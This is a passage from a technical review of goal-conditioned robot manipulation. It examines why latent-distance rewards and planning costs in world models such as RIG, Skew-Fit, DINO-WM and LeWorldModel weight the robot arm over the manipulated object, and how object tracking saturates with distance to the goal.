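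*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026) found that horizontal position supplied 0.5–0.7% of the latent distance between predicted end states and the goal. Scoring plans by the position decoded from the same latents raised success from 1.7% to 94.2%. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) also found that position is easy to decode from a latent even though plain latent distance ranks positions poorly.

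Latent distance can track the task's state better with patch features than with a compact embedding. Hu and colleagues compared latent distance between pairs of images with distance in the task's state variables. For DINO-WM, which uses patch features, the rank correlation was 0.70 on Push-T and 0.46 on the cube task. For LeWorldModel, which uses a compact embedding, it was 0.13 and 0.00. Averaging over patches may still underweight a small object, but removing the patches doesn't solve that problem.

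Predictive training can also leave the object out of the embedding altogether, for a reason unrelated to its size. *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses encoders that learn by predicting their own next embedding. Some of the losses used to train them penalise whatever the predictor cannot predict. The arm is easy to predict because it follows the robot's actions. An object is still most of the time and moves only on contact, so the actions explain little of its movement.

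Ren and colleagues simulated an arm and an object with simple linear dynamics and gave the encoder too few latent dimensions to represent both. Under one prediction loss, the encoder kept the arm and dropped the object in about half of the runs. A common variant, which holds the prediction target fixed during each update, kept the object but represented the arm's movement less faithfully. Making the object larger in the camera view would not address this cause of object loss.

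### The 2024 study of object positions

In *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation*, Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2024) looked for the same imbalance in agents that learn a world model by reconstructing their observations, then train a policy on imagined sequences. Such agents had done surprisingly badly at placing objects. On one shelf-placing task, DreamerV3 was still at around 25% success after two million steps, while a simpler method quickly reached 100%.

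Two agents, Dreamer and FOCUS, were trained to move either the tip of an arm or a cube to a target. Dreamer encodes the whole scene in one latent, and FOCUS adds a separate latent for each object. In one version of each task, a marker in the image showed the target, and in the other, the agent received only the target's coordinates.

Both agents did much better with the marker. Ferraro and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction loss, in which three coordinates are outweighed by three colour values for every pixel. They tested this by shrinking the marker on the arm-reaching task. Below 5 pixels across, Dreamer represented the target's position poorly, and with a single-pixel marker it did as badly as with coordinates. A disc 5 pixels across covers about 20 pixels, the same as the invented puck.

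Giving the target a very large weight in the loss also let Dreamer learn, but the best weight could differ from task to task. The researchers preferred to bypass the bottleneck. One fix gives the target's coordinates directly to the policy and computes the reward from the object's decoded position. Another, for FOCUS, compares only the object's latent with a target latent.

| Agent | Average score over four tasks |
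|---|---|
| Dreamer | 0.32 |
| FOCUS | 0.29 |
| Dreamer with direct coordinates | 0.60 |
| FOCUS with direct coordinates | 0.67 |
| FOCUS with object latent | 0.70 |

The score is exp(−d/D), not a success rate. Here d is the object's distance from its target and D is the target's distance from the origin. Objects normally start near the origin, so an agent that never touches the object scores about e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. On the cube task, both unmodified agents scored 0.35, no better than leaving the cube alone. The fixes raised the cube score to between 0.54 and 0.75, but the best score on pick-and-place was 0.48.

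Most of this evidence concerns the target, since both agents reconstructed the cube's own position accurately. A further test, with goal images, is closer to the case of the arm and the puck. Ferraro and colleagues ran LEXA, an agent that compares whole-scene latents, with a reward based on the angle between the current latent and the goal's. LEXA did best on the task where only the arm moves. It failed on the tasks with objects, where it concentrated on matching the arm. The version of FOCUS that compares object latents did better on those tasks.

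Later work suggests that a separate latent for each object may not be enough. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (2025) describes a model of this type that reconstructs and predicts scenes well but sometimes makes policy learning unstable when the robot touches things. The paper's tentative explanation is that contact briefly disturbs the object latents, and that the latents occasionally switch which object they represent.

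Supplying coordinates has also not been enough in newer planners. In *Supervise What Decides Success*, a predictor built on frozen DINOv2 features received the hand's position as an input, yet the hand position read from the latent was off by more than the 2 cm the task allowed. So a latent can encode even a large arm imprecisely. Making the hand's position a training target for LeWorldModel cut the error on a stacking task from 3.2 cm to 0.14 cm, but success did not improve. Success rose from 30% to 35% only when the object's position was also a target.

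Hu and colleagues compared two ways of using the same state labels in training. One trained the latent so that a readout could recover the state, and the other trained latent distances to follow state distances. Training with the readout made the state highly decodable but improved planning less consistently than training the distances.

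## Reinforcement-learning policies that align the arm and leave the object

If the arm dominates latent distance, a policy trained on that distance should tend to match the arm's pose and neglect the object. The first experiments with such policies seemed to show that this was not a problem.

### RIG's comparison of three rewards

To test latent distance as a reward, Nair and colleagues trained RIG on simulated puck pushing with three different rewards, keeping everything else the same. The first was the straight-line distance between embeddings. The second was a weighted distance that gives more weight to the embedding entries the encoder estimates with less uncertainty. The third was the mean squared pixel error, which required the decoder to generate an image of each imagined goal.

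The straight-line distance clearly beat the weighted one and led to faster learning than pixel error. It did at least as well as either alternative on all three simulated tasks in the comparison. Nair and colleagues suspected that very small encoder variances made some of the weighted rewards enormous, which would make learning harder.

RIG also performed nearly as well as an agent trained on true positions. With two pucks it did better than that agent, probably because the reward based on true positions had local minima. In 15 tests on the physical arm, the puck ended an average of 4.5 cm from its goal, measured by hand, compared with 14.9 cm for a baseline trained on pixel error. An agent that only posed its arm would be unlikely to get that result, so in 2018 there was good reason to think latent distance had solved the reward problem.

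The simulated scores were less demanding because they included the arm's error as well as the puck's. *LEAF* (2020), a later paper on exploration, scored image-based pushing in a similar way, combining the puck's two coordinates with the hand's two. If both start 10 cm from their goals, the combined straight-line error is 14.1 cm, and an agent can cut it to 10 cm by moving the hand to its goal without touching the puck.

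RIG's encoder may also have had more help than the published algorithm suggests. *Skew-Fit*, written a year later by the same six researchers (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019), mentions that RIG's VAE was pretrained on images sampled uniformly from each environment's states. The puck appears all over the table in these images. When a random policy collects the images, the puck may stay near its starting point in most of them, in which case the encoder gains less by recording its position.

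### Skew-Fit and the choice of practice goals

Without that pretraining, RIG's imagined goals often showed the puck in its starting position, and in a door-opening task they always showed the door closed. A robot that practises only such goals has little incentive to touch the puck or the door.

Skew-Fit changes which goals the robot practises. It gives each stored image s the weight

w(s) = q(s)^α, with α between −1 and 0

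where q(s) is the VAE's estimate of how common the image is. Suppose one puck position is 100 times rarer than another. With α = −1 its weight is 100 times larger, so the two positions come up equally often as goals. With α = −½ the weight is 10 times larger, and the rare position is still under-represented, though by less. The VAE then trains on the reweighted images, the robot practises the new goals, and the cycle repeats. Pong and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the goals eventually cover all reachable states evenly.

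The reward was still RIG's, computed from the whole image.

Pong and colleagues scored only the object, using the puck's distance from its goal, the door's angle or the position of a lifted object. Skew-Fit beat RIG and several other ways of choosing goals on all three simulated tasks, with six random seeds each. On pushing, reweighting with α = −1 halved the puck's final distance from its goal. On a physical robot, RIG only started to open a door after five hours of training, while Skew-Fit opened it almost every time after five and a half. A person judged by eye whether the door had reached the right angle.

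In an early record of neglected objects, Pong and colleagues counted how often each agent picked up the object while training on the lifting task. For the earlier methods, the rate hardly rose after the first 100,000 steps. The researchers wrote that these methods "fail to pay attention to the object" and attributed this to their practice goals. Skew-Fit's success shows that the practice goals were at least part of the problem, but every version of RIG in the comparison used the same kind of reward, so the experiment could not show whether the reward also contributed.

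### What Skew-Fit did when the arm and puck had separate goals

In 2020, Wang and colleagues compared ROLL with a Skew-Fit baseline on five simulated tasks, with six seeds each, and scored them only on the object. ROLL chooses goals the same way as Skew-Fit but computes the reward from images with the arm and background removed.

Three of the tasks came from the Skew-Fit paper: pushing a puck on an open table, opening a door and picking up an object. The other two were new hurdle tasks, in which walls on the table form a left and a right corridor. The arm and the puck start on the right, and the goal image shows the puck in the left corridor and the arm in the right one.

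The published coordinates show how easy it was to match only the arm. In the Hurdle-Top version, the hand starts between 4 and 10 cm from its goal position, but the robot has to push the puck at least 12 cm sideways and around a wall.

ROLL did much better than Skew-Fit on every task except door opening. Skew-Fit did especially poorly on the hurdle tasks, where Wang and colleagues report that its policy always aligned the arm instead of the puck. In a figure caption, they make the weaker claim that the policy "often ignores the puck". They give no count, so the learning curves are firmer evidence than the word "always". The curves show that the puck stayed far from its goal, but they can't show where the arm went.

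Skew-Fit probably didn't fail only because the arm hid the puck from the camera. The arm often hides the puck in Hurdle-Top while pushing it up the left corridor, but Skew-Fit also failed in Hurdle-Bottom, where the arm very rarely hides it.

A larger embedding did not help either. Skew-Fit's encoder described the open-table scene with only four numbers, and performance fell slightly when Wang and colleagues increased this to six.

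### Latent distance plotted against object distance

Wang and colleagues also tested the reward directly. For each task, they took a set of camera images and one goal image, and plotted the latent distance against the object's true distance from its goal. They did this once for the whole-scene encoder and once for the encoder that sees only the object.

With a good reward, latent distance would increase with the puck's distance from its goal and vary little among images at the same puck distance. The object-only encoder came much closer to this on all five tasks than the whole-scene encoder, which produced widely varying latent distances for images with the same object distance.

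The pixel example from the previous section shows how an arm can produce that scatter. The squared distance was 50 when the puck was correctly placed but the arm was elsewhere, and only 10 when the puck was misplaced but the arm matched the photo. On a plot of such images, many points with a misplaced puck would lie below points with a correctly placed one.

Wang and colleagues give no correlation coefficients for the plots, and they use only one goal image per task, so it is unclear how much the pattern varies between goals.

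The two encoders also learned from different images. The whole-scene encoder started with 2,000 images collected by a random policy and later trained on images from the robot's own practice. For the object-only encoder, the researchers collected 2,000 images with the object placed at random positions. Its better correlation may come partly from the wide variation in object position, in addition to the arm's absence from view. Training the whole-scene encoder on the same varied object positions would separate the two effects, but the paper does not include that test.

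### Why door opening was different

Skew-Fit learned door opening about as fast as ROLL and ended with a similar error. Wang and colleagues do not explain why, but the setup suggests some reasons.

A door is much larger than a puck and changes a large part of the image when it swings, so it should have more influence on both the encoder's training and the latent distance. The arm's pose also carries information about the door, because the hand and the door move together once the robot hooks the handle. An agent trying to match a hand position near an open door's handle may have to open the door to get there.

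The simulation also did not reset the hand or the door between episodes. A door opened by accident stayed open for the next attempt, so both agents practiced with the door at different angles.

Embedding size is a less likely explanation. Skew-Fit used 16 dimensions for door opening and only 4 for open-table pushing, but it also used 16 for picking up the object, where it did much worse than ROLL.

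Even on the door task, the object-only distance followed the true angle more closely than the whole-scene distance did, but the whole-scene reward was evidently still accurate enough to learn from. Skew-Fit's success with a physical door is therefore limited evidence about pushing small objects.

### How much depends on the goal image

Evaluators can make arm matching look common or rare by choosing where to place the arm in the goal image. The arm's position differs a good deal across the five tasks.

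| Task | Arm and object in the goal image | Skew-Fit's result |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing on an open table | Positions drawn from overlapping areas | Much worse than ROLL |
| Two hurdle tasks | Always in different corridors, at least 10 cm apart | Much worse, with the arm aligned and the puck left |
| Picking up an object | Object in the air in 75% of goals | Much worse than ROLL |
| Opening a door | Arm within a box 5 × 20 × 15 cm, door at up to 48° | About the same as ROLL |

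In the pickup task, an object in the air normally has to be in the gripper, so matching the arm's pose is part of the task. But a robot can match most of the goal image by raising an empty gripper to the right height while the object stays on the table. Skew-Fit's weak result here suggests that a whole-scene reward can cause problems even when the positions of the arm and object in the goal image are related. Wang and colleagues describe arm matching only for the hurdle tasks, so the result doesn't prove that the robot raised an empty gripper.

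On the open table, the goal positions of the arm and the puck are largely unrelated. If the simulator draws them independently from the published ranges, they are typically about 12 cm apart, much like in the hurdle tasks. Skew-Fit still learned to push the puck on the open table, though less well than ROLL, so unrelated positions don't seem to be enough to make a policy ignore the object completely. The walls may matter because they lengthen the path the robot must take to match both positions.

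A rough calculation shows how that could work. It uses the four distances from the pixel example's table and assumes that the robot receives a penalty equal to the current distance at every step, indefinitely. The discount factor is 0.99, as in these experiments. The step counts are invented. The two right-hand columns give the total penalty, so lower is better.

| Plan | Using distance | Using squared distance |
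|---|---|---|
| Align the arm in 5 steps and leave the puck | 339 | 1,245 |
| Open table: deliver the puck in 12 steps, return the arm in 5 | 119 | 899 |
| Hurdles: deliver the puck in 20 steps, return the arm in 15 | 222 | 1,665 |

On the open table, delivering the puck and aligning the arm is the better plan whether or not the reward squares the distance. With hurdles, leaving the puck is the best policy if the distance is squared, and more training will not change that. If the distance is not squared, the best policy delivers the puck, so an agent that leaves it has failed to discover the longer plan. Pong and colleagues define Skew-Fit's reward without the square, while Wang and colleagues write it with one.

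The puck's weight in the distance also matters. In the hurdle task, if a misplaced puck added less than about 3.5 to the squared distance instead of 10, leaving it would be the better plan even without squaring the distance.

Wang and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would keep the policy and the puck's target fixed and change only the arm's position in the goal image. Their hurdle tasks differ from open-table pushing in the walls, the starting positions and the goals, so the results do not show how much each difference contributes.

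### Later evidence

An agent can learn to rely on the arm even without a latent-distance reward. *Latent Plans for Task-Agnostic Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Rosete-Beas, Mees and colleagues, 2022) trained a policy on recordings of people steering a robot arm without a set task. The reward was 1 if a segment of the recording ended exactly at the goal image and 0 otherwise.

When goals are picked in the usual way, the arm matches the goal image in every rewarded example but not in most unrewarded ones. A Q-function could therefore predict the reward well from the arm's pose alone. To counter this, Rosete-Beas and colleagues added goal images in which the arm's pose was similar to the one the robot reached but the objects were arranged differently, and gave these a reward of 0. The Q-function then has to use the objects' arrangement to distinguish success from failure. They also gave these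 examples to the reinforcement-learning baseline, so comparing their method with the baseline doesn't show how much the examples reduced arm matching.

In 2024, Ferraro and colleagues saw arm matching in LEXA, which is the closest result to the hurdle one. LEXA used a different encoder and a different distance measure, so the behaviour isn't limited to Skew-Fit or to a beta-VAE.

In the same year, *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger set of test tasks for goal-conditioned agents that learn from recorded data, including camera-based versions of tasks such as moving cubes and solving puzzles. Each goal is a complete state of the simulator, including the robot's pose, and each task has its own criterion for success. The benchmark reports the average success rate over five goals per task. A failed agent counts the same whether it copied the arm's pose or did nothing,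 so researchers who want to measure arm matching have to record the final positions of the arm and the objects separately.

Irrelevant objects can cause a similar problem. *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (2026) compares a policy that receives a goal image with one that receives a more abstract visual prompt. With three objects on the table, the goal-image policy succeeded in 40% of attempts to move or group objects, and the visual-prompt policy in 70%. The paper suggests that objects irrelevant to the task had shifted slightly in the goal image, and that the policy tried to reproduce those shifts. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, since the two policies differ in the kind of instruction they receive.

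Goal images with no robot in them can remove the arm's pose from the instruction. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a policy trained on both human and robot data. At test time, its goal images showed the desired arrangement with human hands in place of the robot's grippers. The robot cannot reproduce a human hand, so it has to infer the arrangement from the objects. The paper's results are consistent with the idea that training on both kinds of data helps the policy do this. They concern what a policy can learn to extract from a goal image, and leave open whether a latent-distance reward would work with the same images.

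## Arm dominance in pretrained features

Skew-Fit's encoder was a small beta-VAE trained on images of a single scene, so a larger encoder might have represented the puck. Planners such as DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC use far larger pretrained encoders. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several such encoders in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* and found that planning worked best with the DINO family. They suggest that DINO features separate objects sharply, so that a moving object changes the features of only a few patches.

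Their Meta-World tests could hardly have exposed arm dominance, because the only two tasks were reaching a point and reaching a point with a wall in the way, and success in both depends only on the hand's position. On tasks with objects, their planner succeeded in 70% of attempts at Push-T and 31% of attempts at placing an object in a simulated kitchen. Those success rates don't show how often a failed attempt ended with the arm in the right pose.

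Two studies from November 2026 tested the cost itself by replacing the learned predictor with the real simulator, so prediction errors could not cause a bad ranking. Sakib and colleagues worked in Meta-World, and Pengju Liu and Caiwen Ding ran a larger set of simulated manipulation tests in *DOCK*.

### Moving the hand and the object separately

Sakib and colleagues calculated the joint angles that put the robot's hand at a chosen point, which let them place the arm and the object independently. They then compared two changes to the scene:

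ratio = (distance caused by shifting only the hand by 5 cm) / (distance caused by leaving only the object off target by the success threshold)

The success threshold is the largest error that still counts as success. A ratio of 10 means that correcting a 5 cm error in the hand's position lowers the cost ten times as much as moving the object from the success threshold to its exact target. For each of nine tasks with objects, the ratio is the median over 30 placements.

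| Image representation | Ratio across the nine tasks |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 6.3 to 35 |
| DINOv2 | 2.6 to 14 |
| SigLIP and V-JEPA 2 | within about 2 to 14 |
| CLIP | 1.0 for sliding a plate, 1.9 to 16 for the other eight |

Pretrained features reduced the imbalance compared with pixels, but the hand still outweighed the object in almost every case. The type of pretraining made little difference, whether the model learned from images alone (DINOv2), video (V-JEPA 2), or images paired with captions (CLIP and SigLIP). CLIP weighted the hand and object about equally on one task, but its hand-to-object ratio reached 16 on another.

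The ratio depends on the two displacements in its definition. If a task's threshold is well below 5 cm, part of the ratio reflects the hand's longer movement. An untouched object also usually lies much further from its target than the threshold, so leaving it alone may add more to the cost than the ratio suggests. The ratio measures how sensitive the cost is near the goal, which isn't enough to predict what a planner will do from the start of a task.

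Sakib and colleagues also compared real start and goal images. Patches showing the robot filled roughly half the image but accounted for 72–79% of the squared feature distance. The arm dominated partly because it was large in this camera view and partly because its patches changed more. On average, a robot patch contributed about 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as a patch elsewhere, where most of the scene stays still.

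### Why the planner failed all 72 object episodes

In the closed-loop test, Sakib and colleagues used Terver and colleagues' released planner, which has a frozen DINOv2 encoder. The planner received the final goal image and replanned throughout each episode. It failed all 12 attempts at each of six tasks: pressing a button, pushing an object, opening a drawer, sliding a plate, opening a faucet and opening a window.

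The planner closed the drawer every time, probably because the hand can hardly reach its final position without pushing the drawer shut. To open a drawer, the hand has to go to the handle first, but it can match its final pose without going there.

Arm dominance may not be the only cause of these failures. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that the official Meta-World test for this planner places the goal 100 steps ahead, while each plan covers only 30. No candidate plan can reach the goal image, so the planner has to choose between partial results. In 44 failures under this test, the first 30 actions of an expert's successful attempt never had a lower predicted cost than the planner's own candidates.

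But distant goals don't explain the failures by themselves. The planner reached past a wall in 96% of attempts, so it could get the arm to a distant goal by replanning. It also averaged 68% success on the six object tasks with the cost function that rewards approaching the object and then moving it, so it could plan far enough ahead when the cost function rewarded the right intermediate steps.

Jia and colleagues also built shorter tasks from 30-step segments of expert recordings, so that a plan could reach the goal. With its learned predictor, DINO-WM left the object within 5 cm of its goal in 80 of 112 tasks, but got both the object and the hand that close in only 45. In 35 tasks, the object was in place but the hand was not, the reverse of Skew-Fit's behaviour.

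They traced many of these failures to the predictions. They measured how well the cost separated successes from failures using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.94 for images of the real outcomes but 0.54 for predicted outcomes.

This result limits the case against pretrained features, because whole-image distance could detect success when the goal was close. It is weaker evidence that the distance gives the object enough weight, because success also required the hand to be in place. When two real outcomes differed only in the hand, the cost ranked them correctly 99% of the time, but a cost dominated by the arm would also do well on those pairs.

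### Why a frame 20 steps ahead works

Sakib and colleagues then changed only the planner's target, from the final goal image to the frame 20 steps ahead in a demonstration of the same episode. With the same cost function, search method and simulator, the planner now solved 65 of the 72 object episodes, including 6 of 12 for pushing and 59 of 60 for the other five tasks.

Suppose the task is to open a drawer, and the final image shows the drawer pulled out with the hand beside it. If the arm dominates the planning objective, a planner can score well by moving the hand straight to its final position and leaving the drawer shut. In the demonstration, the hand first moves to the handle, then moves back while holding it. A planner that copies the arm's pose throughout these frames also pulls the drawer open.

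The cost still gives the object little weight, but the demonstration links the object's movement to the arm's. As long as contact holds, moving the arm to its target position also moves the object to its own. The 20-step target is within the planner's 30-step range, so it avoids the problem that Alrasheed and colleagues found with targets well beyond the rollout.

If the hand slips off the handle, moving it back as in the demonstration will still lower the arm-dominated cost. Pushing may have been harder for a similar reason, since the robot doesn't hold the object, which can drift away from the hand. Sakib and colleagues do not explain the lower score.

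They describe the 65 successes as an upper bound rather than the performance of a usable robot controller, because the planner had perfect predictions and a demonstration of the episode it was trying to solve. Their proposed planner, Graph Anchors, instead finds nearby targets among the world model's training images.

### A small pusher can dominate too

Push-T has no robot arm, only a small disc that pushes the block. Sakib and colleagues tested whether LeWorldModel's latent distance correctly ranks pairs of recorded states by how close the block is to its goal pose. It was correct for only 54% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of steps along recorded routes ranked 68% of pairs correctly.

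The cost looked much better when they measured the progress of the whole scene. It identified the better neighbouring state 91% of the time when one recorded move from the goal, and 74% of the time when six moves away. A general test of progress can therefore miss a failure to track the object. LeWorldModel solved 5% of episodes with goals 150 steps ahead, and it often moved the disc into place but left the block behind.

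The size of the gap between 54% and 68% is uncertain because it is hard to reconcile with the results Sakib and colleagues report by the block's distance from its goal. Latent distance scored 80% near the goal, 50% at mid-range and 53% far away, while the route measure scored 78%, 55% and 53%. The two measures differ by at most 5 percentage points at each distance, compared with 14 overall.

LeWorldModel also learns its encoder from the task's own images, so this experiment provides little evidence about pretrained features. Jia and colleagues tested pretrained features on Push-T, with goals 30 steps ahead. DINO-WM put the block in place in 79 of 96 episodes and met the full criterion, which includes the pusher, in 62. In 29 of the 34 failures, a known solution had a lower predicted cost than every candidate the planner had tried, so a better search might have helped.

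That comparison doesn't rule out a bias towards the pusher, because the known solution reproduces the goal image exactly. In the earlier pixel example, a perfect match also had the lowest cost, even though the arm counted five times as much as the puck. To test for the bias, researchers would need to compare two imperfect outcomes, one with only the block in place and one with only the pusher in place.

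### 108,000 executed candidates

Liu and Ding tested the cost on many imperfect outcomes. They took 360 states from six types of task that involved reaching for, picking up or placing an object, or some combination of these. From each state, they ran 300 candidate action sequences in the simulator and encoded the resulting images with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The candidates came from the first round of a search partway through an episode.

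Their oracle cost adds up the errors relevant to each task:

- the distance from hand to object, divided by 20 cm
- the height still missing from a 5 cm lift, divided by 5 cm
- the distance from object to goal, divided by 15 cm

For a pure placing task, only the last term counts. For a task that combines all the stages, all three do.

The feature cost ranked the candidates similarly whether it used predicted features or images of the real outcomes, with a rank correlation of 0.71. But its correlation with the oracle cost was only 0.006 for predictions and 0.026 for real outcomes, so perfect predictions would have made almost no difference.

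In 87 of the 360 states, the candidates included both successes and failures. The average AUROC for these states was 0.514 (95% interval 0.483 to 0.545), so the cost function separated successes from failures no better than chance. Jia and colleagues' score of 0.94 came from completed plans whose goals were within reach, while Liu and Ding tested early candidates from a search. A cost function may separate successes from failures when a task is nearly finished and still be a poor guide when the planner has to choose its next move.

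### Where the feature cost comes from

Liu and Ding split the squared feature difference in each patch among the background, robot and object, according to how much of the patch each filled. On average, the background accounted for 64.1% of the difference, the robot for 33.1% and the object for 2.8%.

A region can supply much of the cost without affecting the planner's choice, provided it adds the same amount to every candidate. Liu and Ding therefore also calculated each region's share of the variation between candidates:

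v = Cov(S, T) / Var(T)

where S is the region's cost, T is the total cost, and the covariance and variance are taken over the 300 candidates from one state. The object's share was only 0.31%.

These figures probably understate the object's influence. The regions come from the candidate image, so if the object is missing from its goal position, the mismatch there counts as background or robot. The arm's empty goal position can also count as background, which may explain part of the background's 64% share. Because the encoder mixes information between patches, an object can also change the features of patches that don't show it. Counting the object's goal position as well might roughly double its 2.8% share in a simple case, but that would still be far below the other regions' shares.

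The small share of variation also has a cause outside the encoder. The object may hardly have moved in many candidates. In the pure placing tests, the robot wasn't touching the object in 59 of 60 states, so even a perfect measure of the object's position would have varied little between candidates.

The arm's visual dominance can't fully explain the near-zero correlation with the oracle. In a pure reaching task, a cost that follows the arm should be useful. But in a combined task, the goal image probably shows the hand at the object's destination, while the oracle also rewards moving the hand towards the object. Minimizing the cost could then move the hand away from an object it hasn't yet picked up. Liu and Ding report an average over all six task types, so the size of this effect is unknown.

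### Six encoders, with and without the arm

To see whether DINOv3 was unusual, Liu and Ding tried other encoders on the same 360 states. No version of the feature cost had a correlation with the oracle above 0.144. They then compared six encoders on 21 tasks in simulated kitchens where the robot had to place an object it was already holding, again with 300 executed candidates per task. They rendered each outcome with the robot visible and with it removed.

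| Cost | Correlation with object's distance to goal, robot removed | Robot visible |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 0.097 | 0.231 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.111 | 0.206 |
| DINOv3-L | 0.045 | 0.200 |
| V-JEPA 2-L | 0.037 | 0.143 |
| V-JEPA 2.1-L, single image | 0.064 | 0.213 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 0.009 | 0.153 |
| Distance between centres of object masks | 0.868 | 0.452 |

The simulator supplied object masks, which mark the pixels that show the object. The distance between the masks' centres in the two images tracked the object's progress far better than any encoder did. This distance tracked progress less well when the robot was visible, probably because the arm sometimes hid the object.

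All six encoders did worse without the arm, so the arm was not only a distraction. Because a held object moves with the gripper, the arm's position added rough information about the object's location to the cost.

The weak results without the arm need another explanation. One possibility is a flat region in the cost like the one in the pixel example, where moving the puck closer to its goal position did not reduce the cost until the two overlapped. In 17 of the 21 tasks, no candidate brought the object within 15 cm of its goal, so there may have been little overlap for the encoder to detect, even with the arm removed from the image.

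### Do the features contain the object's position?

The two studies' results seem to conflict. Sakib and colleagues used a linear readout of frozen DINOv2 features to locate the object, with an error of 0.14 to 0.77 times the task's success threshold. Liu and Ding trained readouts on frozen DINOv3 features, but these could barely rank placement outcomes.

Liu and Ding's readouts were accurate when the arm was informative. A small neural network predicted the distance between hand and object with a correlation of 0.940 in reaching tasks. For the height of a lifted object, the correlation fell to 0.218. In placing tasks, Liu and Ding predicted the object's position in the candidate and goal images and calculated the distance between the two positions. That distance had a correlation of 0.010 with the true distance, and two other kinds of readout did no better. Liu and Ding suggest that the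 reaching result came from the arm's configuration rather than an accurate estimate of the object's position.

The placing test required much greater precision than Sakib and colleagues' test. In a typical state, the best and worst of the 300 candidates differed by only 6.7 mm in their true distance to the goal. For a Meta-World task with a 5 cm threshold, the errors Sakib and colleagues report would be about 7 to 39 mm. A readout with errors of that size could show whether the task was nearly complete and still be unable to rank the placement candidates.

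The placing test was harder still for two reasons. Liu and Ding fitted each readout on 40 states, and because the object barely moved within a state, the 12,000 images contained roughly 40 distinct object positions. Two of the three readouts also used features averaged over the whole image, and much of an object's effect on that average can stay the same when the object moves from one patch to another. The third could use individual patches but had the same shortage of object positions.

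In another experiment, Liu and Ding got a much better result by averaging the frozen features only over patches covered by the object's mask and training a readout to predict how far the object had moved. On the 21 kitchen tasks, distances from this readout correlated with the true distances at 0.862 when the robot was absent and 0.341 when it was visible.

| Study and features | What the readout had to do | Result |
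|---|---|---|
| Sakib and colleagues, frozen DINOv2 patches | Locate the object in Meta-World | Error of 0.14–0.77 times the success threshold |
| *DOCK*, frozen DINOv3, whole image | Rank outcomes that typically span 6.7 mm | Correlation of 0.006–0.013 |
| *DOCK*, frozen DINOv3, object's patches | Rank outcomes for a held object | Correlation of 0.862 without the robot, 0.341 with it |

The last result doesn't prove that the encoder can find the object unaided, because the mask already shows where it is. The masks' centres alone gave a correlation of 0.868, slightly higher than the readout's 0.862. The readout also had a median error of 24 mm, more than three times the range in the earlier placing test.

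Together, the studies suggest that frozen features can contain an object's position to within a few centimetres, but neither shows that they contain it to within a few millimetres. Sakib and colleagues' result is more relevant to the 72 failures, because in those tasks the position was available at about the precision the task required, but the plain distance depended little on it.

Other work confirms that a good readout doesn't guarantee a good planning objective. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of LeWorldModel on Push-T. For four of them, linear readouts of the state and actions were almost equally accurate, with R² scores within 0.03 of each other (1 is a perfect fit), but planning success ranged from 49% to 93%. Every version planned with the same straight-line distance, so the gap came from differences in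 what the models had learned that the readout scores didn't show.

Comparisons between encoders support the same conclusion. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) reports that readouts estimated the states of the arm and objects more precisely from V-JEPA 2 than from DINOv2 on LIBERO-10, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Yet Terver and colleagues had found that planning worked better with DINO encoders than with V-JEPA ones. The two studies used different tasks and fed frames to the encoders differently, so they don't contradict each other directly. Still, the encoder with the more precise readouts could be the worse one for planning.

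## When latent distance stops tracking distance to the goal

LeWorldModel often fails in the TwoRoom maze when the goal is far away. Arm dominance can't explain these failures, because it requires something in view that can match the goal image while the object stays put. In TwoRoom, the camera looks down on a dot in two rooms joined by a doorway, and only the dot's position changes between images.

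Latent distance can stop tracking true distance to the goal in two ways, saturation and inversion. With saturation, it rises with true distance near the goal and then levels off, so a state 100 units away scores about the same as one 200 units away. With inversion, it falls as true distance grows, so the agent can improve its score by moving away from the goal. Both can occur when there is only one thing to track, whereas arm dominance gives too much weight to the wrong part of the scene, even when the goal is close.

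### Latent distance in TwoRoom

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt LeWorldModel from its published code and paper and trained it on TwoRoom. The most accurate rebuilt version reached 94% of goals 25 steps ahead, but only 26% of goals 100 steps ahead. The released LeWorldModel weights reached 84% and 14%. On the 100-step goals, both models finished farther from the goal than an agent acting at random.

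Singh looked for the cause in a second paper, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*. The predictor was accurate enough for the planner, which looks only 25 steps ahead. Even at 75 steps, the predictor's error was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. Singh then encoded images of recorded positions and compared the latent distance between each pair with the straight-line distance between the dots.

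| True distance (maze units) | Pairs | Mean latent distance | Correlation within the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 648 | 15.92 | 0.67 |
| 20–40 | 1,288 | 18.52 | 0.18 |
| 40–60 | 1,208 | 19.68 | 0.12 |
| 60–80 | 1,329 | 20.04 | 0.10 |
| 80–100 | 960 | 20.61 | 0.12 |
| 100–120 | 733 | 20.68 | −0.03 |
| 120–150 | 691 | 20.60 | falling |
| 150–300 | 283 | 19.93 | falling |

The latent distance levels off by the time the goal is about 80 units away and starts to fall beyond about 120. The original weights produce the same pattern. Between 80 and 300 units, latent distance falls by 2.2% with the original weights and by 3.3% with Singh's.

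Planning success similarly fell with distance to the goal. In the test with goals 100 steps ahead, Singh's version reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. In 26 of its 37 failures, the agent ended farther from the goal than it began. The median final distance was 1.41 times the starting distance.

The average reversal is small, however, and probably doesn't drive the agent away from the goal by itself. The 7,140 pairs are exactly as many as 120 images can form, so the far end of the table may depend on a few positions. A flat cost gives the agent no overall direction, so it follows local dips that an average over many goals hides.

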